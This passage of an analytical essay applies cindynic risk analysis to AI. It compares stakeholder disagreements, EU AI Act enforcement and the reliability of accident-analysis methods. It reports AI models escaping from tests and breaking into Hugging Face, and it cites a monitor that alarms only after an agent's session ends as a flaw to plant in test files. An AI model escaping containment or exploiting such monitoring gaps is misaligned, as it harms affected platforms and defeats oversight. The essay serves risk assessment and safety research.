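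People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The researchers conclude that staff and the public probably share a theory of the labour market but have different experience of what AI can do. Much of their disagreement therefore belongs in the grid's data row, whereas the podcast guests disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. Publishing more about what AI can do might narrow the gap between staff and the public but would probably do less to reconcile LeCun and Yampolskiy.

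The 91 per cent figure covers only staff who responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Employees may see capabilities before the public does, but they also have a stake in the company's success, so the survey alone cannot show whether their answers reflect better data or wishful thinking.

It also covered mainly capabilities and the economy, so it could not show much about values. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, whose surveys did cover wider concerns, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the public was willing to use AI for chores but feared that it would erode core human abilities and prove impossible to control. Treating "the public" as a single actor is itself crude. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 to compare groups, and the margin of error still reached 9.1 percentage points in some states.

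Differences in wording can look like dissonances. Suppose another survey asked when AI would outperform skilled professionals in every kind of office work, and most respondents said around 2050. Their answer would seem to contradict Anthropic's staff. But someone could consistently expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and the broader milestone twenty years later, because the discovery requires success in only one field.

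### Does the EU's research exemption cover an escape?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported its first three break-ins, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still applies once a model escapes from a test.

In Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office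 Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the exchange and adds that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This disagreement belongs in the rules row because the two sides could agree on everything the agents did and still read the law differently. With Truong and colleagues' method, an analyst would probably find a definitional clash over "putting into service", which is also correct and identifies the words that need interpreting. The extended dissonance table adds who can settle the disagreement. The Commission can bring a case, but the EU's courts decide what the law means, and its legislators can change the law.

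Neither tool shows who is right. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori explains that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, which favours Scannell's position. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company uses only internally. Also, in the Act as adopted in 2024, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though an accidental escape may not count as such a test.

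The Commission's own statements also need reconciling. It told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with pretraining, but the official ruled out enforcement during testing. Both can be true if a duty exists before the Commission chooses to enforce it. A table that compares the Commission only with other actors would not show this tension.

An analyst should leave the companies' cells blank for now. Neither company claims the exemption in these accounts, and they may not share Scannell's opinion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that neither immediately answered Bloomberg's questions about possible investigations. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies to its requests for information. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as failures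 of risk assessment during internal research, an argument that would apply more broadly than the official's.

### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November the news site Axios reported a dispute that seems to be about values. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Critics called this a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

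Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", as Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports. He had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The quarrel has at least five parts:

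| Point in dispute | Dimension | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| What Amodei has said | Data | Mills quotes his past remarks; he says careful readers could not draw that conclusion |
| Where a task ends and governing begins | None: a definition | Amodei separates the two; Wang opposes a "handover" of society |
| Whether AI will take over decisions anyway | Models | Many in the industry think so, according to Dean Ball of OpenAI |
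| Whether people should give up decisions that AI makes better | Values | Some Anthropic staff say often yes, according to unnamed sources; Amodei says not always |
| Why executives are taking sides | Goals | Amodei accuses rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" |

Amodei has a fair complaint about the headline, which turned "some decision-making power" into "free will". But Mills had grounds for the narrower claim about decision-making power. In February, Amodei had told *The New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over", though he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well. His distinction between tasks and governance makes most of this consistent, but it fits less easily with his 2024 essay, which imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. The Straits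 Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

Ball told Harvard students that the "silent consensus" exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). This intuition is a forecast, which is easy to mistake for approval, but people who dread the outcome can share it.

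The named executives therefore differ less over values than the headline suggests. All three publicly defend human control, and the evidence for a deeper split comes from anonymous accounts of what some Anthropic employees believe. The executives probably do disagree about life-critical decisions, but they would have to discuss the same examples to identify the disagreement.

The goals row adds a reason for caution about all of them, because everyone in the quarrel had a commercial interest. Amodei said that his rivals repeated slogans without changing their products. However, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, points out that Anthropic had gone public the week before and that its shares fell below their opening-day price on the day Amodei replied.

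### Older ways of comparing the people involved

In a stakeholder analysis, a manager lists everyone with an interest in a decision and often plots them by interest and power. The plot would show that the Commission can fine OpenAI and that Hugging Face cannot, but not what they disagree about. The usual advice is to work closely with powerful stakeholders and keep an eye on weak ones. That may help a manager get a project approved, but it is poor advice for finding danger, because people with little power can know about a danger at first hand, as the workers at Bhopal knew about the leaks.

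Some researchers also draw each stakeholder's beliefs about causes as a diagram, called a cognitive map. A map can show far more than one cell in the models row. Truong and colleagues object that these maps record mainly causes and often rest on the assumption that everyone judges the outcomes alike. The values row helps by showing where those judgments differ.

Analysts also guess what absent people think, a weakness that participatory methods address. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. This gave the public a direct say on rules and values. The organisers still chose the question, and a vote on principles would not have revealed that nobody was rereading patients' messages in the invented surgery case. The grid could help organisers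 see what else to ask.

If the cultural theory of risk is right, the table's five rows are not independent. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to fear according to the way of life they want to defend. For example, someone who distrusts big companies may readily believe that their technology is dangerous. Values would then shape what people enter under data and models.

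Truong and colleagues' results seem to count against this theory, but they do not refute it, because the podcast study shows where arguments diverge, not why each speaker found a premise believable. Dan Kahan and colleagues found in 2012 that Americans with greater scientific literacy were more divided about climate change than those with less. An analyst who finds a dissonance over data should therefore not assume that more data will remove it.

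### Is dissonance dangerous?

Kervern treats dissonances as raising a situation's propensity for accidents. Research on teams gives this mixed support. Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart pooled earlier studies in 2003 and found that teams performed worse when their members disagreed about the task. In 2012 Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn analysed 116 studies and found no strong negative link between such disagreement and performance. The link was more positive where disagreement about the task was less closely associated with personal conflict. These studies measured performance rather than safety, but their results make it hard to treat every dissonance as a hazard.

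Whether the actors depend on a shared understanding matters more. The developer and the surgeries needed to agree on who reread the messages, so their hidden disagreement was dangerous. But people judging an uncertain question benefit from independent views. Truong and colleagues relied on this when they developed their method. They examined cases where the two models gave different answers, and rewrote the instructions when the difference exposed a recurring error. This comparison would not have revealed an error if both models had made the same one.

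Disagreement over AI timelines is closer to the second situation. If Anthropic persuaded the public to share its staff's expectations, the dissonance would disappear, but everyone would prepare for the wrong future if the staff were wrong. Governments and companies still need to agree on some things despite the uncertainty, such as whom to call when an AI agent escapes.

Publishing a dissonance table could also make disagreement worse. Truong and colleagues cite an experiment by Guilbeault and others in which people became less open to opposing arguments after learning that the other person thought differently from them. They suspect that this information made people see the other person as a member of a rival group. An analyst could reduce this risk by not saying who holds each claim until the participants have discussed the evidence.

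### Differences of power

The published table gives each pair of actors one row, whether they are equal partners or a company and a patient, so it doesn't show differences in power. The extra column for who can settle a dissonance partly corrects this. In the dispute over the AI Act, it distinguishes the Commission, which can investigate and fine, from the lawyers, who can only argue.

Power over information is harder to record in the table. The AI Office had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more material after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. A company that holds the transcripts can influence what everyone else enters under data, even if a regulator has the final decision. The analyst should note who supplied each entry and whether anyone else could check it.

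The table leaves some people out. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to keep an issue off the agenda. Executives dominated the quarrel over handing decisions to AI, and the podcast study could include only people whom Fridman had invited. A patient whose treatment depends on an AI system may have strong views about who should decide, but may have made no public statement for an analyst to compare. The analyst can still give patients a column and leave its cells empty until someone has asked patients for their views.

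## How reliable a cindynic study is and whether it can warn in advance

An empty cell is unlikely to mislead anyone, but what appears in a filled cell depends on how the analyst sorted the evidence and, in nearly every published cindynic study, on the analyst already knowing that an accident had happened. Apparently nobody has tested experimentally how much either factor matters, but the IMdR working group left a candid record of where it got stuck.

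### What the working group reported

About halfway through its meetings, the group sent its members a questionnaire. *Cindyniques, la science du danger* summarises the ten replies. Five respondents thought the work had strengthened the case for the approach. Four found it very hard to interpret the information and place it on the five axes, which made them wonder whether the job needs an expert. Two said there were few real cases to use as a reference. Two wanted an outside body to set the group a real case, so that members could see whether a cindynic study predicts anything.

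Ten replies are too few for firm conclusions. But the respondents were volunteers interested in the subject, so it is more informative that four struggled with the sorting than that five liked the approach.

Later the group tried a preventive study of a case with malfunctions but no accident so far. It could not get enough information to describe the context, so it never reached the deficits and dissonances. Members also had trouble choosing the actor networks. They concluded that they would have needed interviews, and that it is hard to bring cindynicists into a project at the design stage. The group ran out of time and went back to studying accidents.

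Lack of information is a believable explanation. After a disaster, investigators can demand documents and question witnesses, and anyone who studies Deepwater Horizon can use what they published. Before an accident, there is no such inquiry to draw on. An advance study therefore needs access that the group didn't have, and its failure doesn't show that cindynics cannot work in advance. Outsiders who study AI companies have the same problem. In the Medicare case, the emails and text messages came out five months after the breach.

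The group had also planned to measure deficits against what the study's sponsors considered satisfactory. This benchmark is risky for prevention, because sponsors who believe their organisation is infallible will be satisfied with very little.

### Lannoy's doubts and Planchette's reply

The three accident studies in the book convinced Lannoy that cindynics can explain a disaster afterwards. He complains about the lack of numbers, and thinks that using the method beforehand is very probably possible but harder. His example is an innovative product, for which there are no regulations, little usable data, and either unvalidated models or none at all.

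This only partly fits AI. Some rules exist, although lawyers dispute how far the EU's AI Act covers testing. Data are plentiful, but outsiders see almost none of the enormous number of transcripts that Anthropic and OpenAI hold, and much of that material concerns older systems. Lannoy's point about validated models applies best, because nobody has a validated way to predict how an AI agent will apply a vague instruction in an unfamiliar setting.

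His objection also affects deficits more than dissonances, because an analyst with no rules or similar products for comparison has little to measure a deficit against. Finding a dissonance only requires comparing two actors. In the invented surgery case, an analyst could have found the danger a week before launch, without any incident data, by asking the developer and one surgery who would reread the routine messages.

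Planchette replies, in the conclusion of the English edition, that a cindynic study can do more than look back and "now allows a priori analyses" of sources of risk that are hard to perceive. He expects these to enrich existing risk analyses, a modest claim that the surgery example supports. However, the only preventive case the working group describes is the one it abandoned. The book's study of home-made masks shows that the deficits can be used to describe a project that has had no accident, but not that they can warn of one. For now Planchette has shown only that advance use is conceivable, and Lannoy's caution is the better guide to how far a manager should rely on it.

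### What hindsight does to a deficit

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 similar organisations will have a serious accident within ten years. An auditor who knows nothing else about one of them should put its chance of an accident at 10 per cent. The auditor then checks it for a deficit that is present in 90 of the 100 organisations that will have accidents. How much the result should change the auditor's estimate depends on how common the deficit is among the other 900.

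| | Deficit in 80% of accident-free organisations | Deficit in 30% of accident-free organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with the deficit that will have an accident | 90 | 90 |
| Organisations with the deficit that will not | 720 | 270 |
| Chance of an accident if the auditor finds the deficit | 90 in 810, about 11% | 90 in 360, or 25% |
| Chance of an accident if the auditor does not find it | 10 in 190, about 5% | 10 in 640, about 1.6% |

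In the 80 per cent case, finding the deficit should barely raise the auditor's estimate of the risk, while not finding it should lower the estimate by more. But a book of accident studies would look exactly the same in both cases, and nobody knows the missing figure for any of the ten systemic deficits.

Several weak signs can add up. Each such deficit multiplies the odds of an accident by 1.125, the ratio of 90 to 80 per cent. Ten independent deficits would raise the odds from 1:9 to about 3.2:9, a chance of roughly 27 per cent. But the ten systemic deficits overlap heavily, as the Mont Blanc case showed, so an auditor who multiplied their ratios would count some of the same evidence several times.

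Knowing the outcome can also distort the 90 per cent. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a historical event and told some of them how it had ended. They judged the ending they had been given more likely than people who had been told nothing did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A cindynic analyst who knows that a plant exploded may likewise read an ordinary memo as a sign of complacency. A deficit might be present in 60 per cent of organisations, whether or not they had accidents, but analysts might record it in 90 per cent of those that did because they look harder there. A manager who trusted their figures and found the deficit would raise a 10 per cent risk to about 14 per cent, even though the deficit is no evidence of higher risk.

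The same doubt applies to the finding that Anthropic and OpenAI failed to learn from experience. Nobody outside the companies knows how long they take to review tests in which nothing goes wrong, or whether other developers are faster.

### Would two analysts agree?

A warning is also hard to act on if a second analyst would have given a different one. Suppose that two analysts sort 100 interview statements into the five rows of the grid and choose the same row for 60 of them. That is 60 per cent raw agreement, but some of it is luck. If both use the five rows equally often, they will agree on about 20 statements by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

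*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5

The analysts achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If both had put half the statements in the models row and spread the rest evenly across the other rows, chance agreement would be about 31 per cent, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.42.

Errors in sorting also compound. To record a dissonance, an analyst needs a statement from each actor in the same row. If the two analysts agree on where each statement belongs 60 per cent of the time, independently, they will agree on both statements only 36 per cent of the time, so one analyst's most important dissonance could easily be missing from the other's table.

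Apparently nobody has published a measurement of how well cindynic analysts agree with one another. The closest evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). Thirty safety professionals learned three methods and used each to analyse a March 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber automated vehicle killed a pedestrian, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. One method, STAMP-CAST, applies the theory behind STPA to past accidents. AcciMap arranges causes by level, from equipment up to government, and AcciNet attaches them to a network of tasks. The researchers compared ten participants' analyses with one another, and all 30 participants' second analyses with their first.

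| Method | Hit rate between analysts (median) | Correlation between analysts (median) | Hit rate with own earlier analysis (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP-CAST | 57% | 0.49 | 54% |
| AcciMap | 42% | 0.31 | 56% |
| AcciNet | 42% | 0.34 | 55% |

The hit rate is the share of entries in one analysis that the other analysis matches. The researchers regarded 80 per cent as acceptable, and no method reached it. Even when the same person analysed the same accident again using the same materials, they matched only a little over half of their earlier entries.

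The task was also easier than a cindynic study in one respect, because the organisers gave participants a list of contributory factors, and for STAMP-CAST a finished control structure. Participants only had to place and classify the factors, whereas a cindynic analyst must also find the facts, choose the actors and pick a benchmark. But most participants were new to the methods and had only an hour for each analysis, so experienced cindynicists with more time might do better.

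The paper also describes an earlier comparison in which three teams using AcciMap in healthcare identified causes at the physical level more consistently than causes at the organisational level. This is a bad sign for the reliability of cindynics, because most entries in its tables are organisational.

STPA has similar problems. When analysts repeated an STPA study, their results were only weakly to moderately consistent, although STPA found more risks than the two other methods tested. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with three other methods, and STPA came closest to a benchmark analysis. But a different analyst applied each method, so STPA may have had the best analyst.

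Analysts can agree with each other and still be wrong. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared participants' analyses with experts' analyses, again using STAMP-CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet, and found only a weak to moderate correlation. A company cannot fix this by commissioning two studies and merging their lists, because the merged list includes the false alarms from both.

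### Numbers for AI risk, and the judgement behind them

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce the kind of numbers that Lannoy finds missing. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use probabilistic risk assessment to break a possible accident into steps and estimate how likely each step is and how severe the result would be.

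In the AI version, assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and means of interacting with the world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry they write scenarios and trace the steps from the system to the harm. They then choose a band for likelihood and another for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card.

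These numbers depend heavily on judgement. An assessor at a nuclear plant can often look up how frequently a type of pump fails, but Wisakanto and colleagues warn that past failures may not predict the behaviour of rapidly changing AI systems. They expect assessors to use structured expert judgement most often for the steps that pass through society. When assessors reach very different estimates, they examine one another's reasons and choose the highest reasonable figure. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it makes the result a cautious figure rather than a best guess.

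Bands express uncertainty more honestly than precise probabilities, but they widen quickly along a chain. If an assessor estimates that each of three steps has a 1 to 10 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of the whole chain lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A manager might ignore the risk at the lower figure and stop a launch at the higher one.

Even so, the bands have an advantage over a cindynic table, because events can show them to be wrong. If assessors give each of 100 deployments a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a certain failure, and 40 of them fail that way, the assessors have clearly misjudged the risk. No outcome would refute a table entry such as "responsibility is diluted". But the framework has no track record either, as its spreadsheet was still an early version in initial user testing when the paper came out.

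An assessor could use cindynic findings as evidence for one step in a chain, such as nobody stopping a dangerous agent in time. If employees name different people when asked who can stop the agent, the assessor has a reason to choose a higher band for that step. To decide how much higher, the assessor would need to know how often employees at companies without incidents give equally confused answers, which is the same missing figure as before.

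### A fair test

The outside test that two members of the working group wanted has a partial precedent. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a comparison of STPA with HAZOP, the chemical industry method that Lannoy likened to cindynics, at a fertiliser plant. The HAZOP team studied a carbon dioxide removal system before the plant opened and produced 436 actions, but missed a cause of a later hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team then studied the same system, without knowing about the fire and using only information from before the plant began operating. It anticipated the causes of the fire with less than half the people and time that the HAZOP team had used.

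This is stronger evidence than an ordinary case study, but the comparison put HAZOP at a disadvantage. The HAZOP team had already missed the cause of the incident used in the comparison, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA on that point. Leveson, who created STPA, doesn't report how many of the STPA team's other warnings were false alarms. The comparison also covers only one plant and one incident.

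*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) used a better design in nuclear power. Teams using different methods predicted how control-room crews would perform nine actions after a pipe in a steam generator broke. Real crews then performed the actions in a simulator in Norway, and an independent group compared the predictions with what the crews did. Using a simulator allowed the group to score many results without waiting for an accident.

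A test of cindynics could borrow from both. No one has run the following design, and its numbers are illustrative. An independent organiser would collect files on 24 AI deployments or internal tests, half of which led to an incident within six months. Each file would stop at the same stage, before anything went wrong. The organiser would leave out famous incidents and remove names so that nobody could recognise a case and know its outcome.

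Four teams would use cindynics, four would use STPA, and four teams of experienced safety engineers would use no set method. Several teams per method are needed to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. All 12 teams would get the same files and number of hours. They could ask the organiser questions, and the organiser would answer only from material written before the cut-off. The comparison with the engineers matters most for judging cindynics, because thoughtful people with no special method might find just as much.

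The organiser would also plant errors in the files, so that some of the right answers were known in advance. Some should be errors that cindynics is suited to finding, such as a supplier's manual that makes customers responsible for checking the output while the customers' own procedures leave it to the supplier. An equal number should suit STPA, such as a monitor that raises its alarm only after the agent's session has ended, and others should favour neither method. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest testing decision-makers with a plausible but logically flawed piece of automated output. The organiser could add a safety summary of this kind to each file and see which teams objected.

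Each team would submit at most ten findings per file, ranked by importance, so that no team could win by listing everything. Each finding would have to say what might go wrong, whom it would affect and how likely it was within six months. An editor would then rewrite the findings in plain language, because a judge who read the word "dissonance" would know which method had produced it. Judges who knew what had happened would score the findings without knowing which team had written them.

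Suppose a team warns of a serious incident in 9 of the 12 files that led to one. If it also warns of one in 8 of the 12 files that did not, a warning multiplies the odds of an incident by only 1.125 and is nearly useless. If it warns in only 3 of those 12, a warning multiplies the odds by 3. The organiser should also measure how closely teams using the same method agree. Twenty-four files would be enough for a pilot but too few to detect a small difference between methods.

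Old files cannot show how a method performs on new systems, so the teams should also study some current deployments. A team that finds a serious danger has to tell the company at once, and if the company fixes it, the prediction can't be tested by waiting for an accident. The organiser can partly solve this by asking the company whether the weakness was real. To test predictions about an AI agent's behaviour, the organiser could follow the nuclear researchers' example and run the agent many times on offline copies of websites. To test predictions about people, the company could agree to an unannounced drill, such as a danger report sent to a public inbox, and time the response.

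A cindynic study might also help a manager understand a situation without predicting anything. Barrett and colleagues propose tests of whether a decision-maker can reason about a safety argument, explain it, predict how it would change if a piece of evidence were weaker, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Barrett and colleagues tried the wider method on an invented robotics company, but no one has yet taken the tests.

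Their questions would suit cindynics well. One asks whether a safety case holds together only because its writers narrowed the system's boundary, which is the same danger as choosing too narrow a situation in cindynics. Another treats a decision-maker's unease as a reason to search for a hidden assumption, much as Kervern took remarks about "heading for a wall" seriously. After the main test, the organiser could give some managers the cindynic tables and others the engineers' plain findings, and ask both groups the same questions. If the managers with the tables did no better, and the engineers had found as many of the planted dissonances, the hours spent on the grids would be hard to justify.
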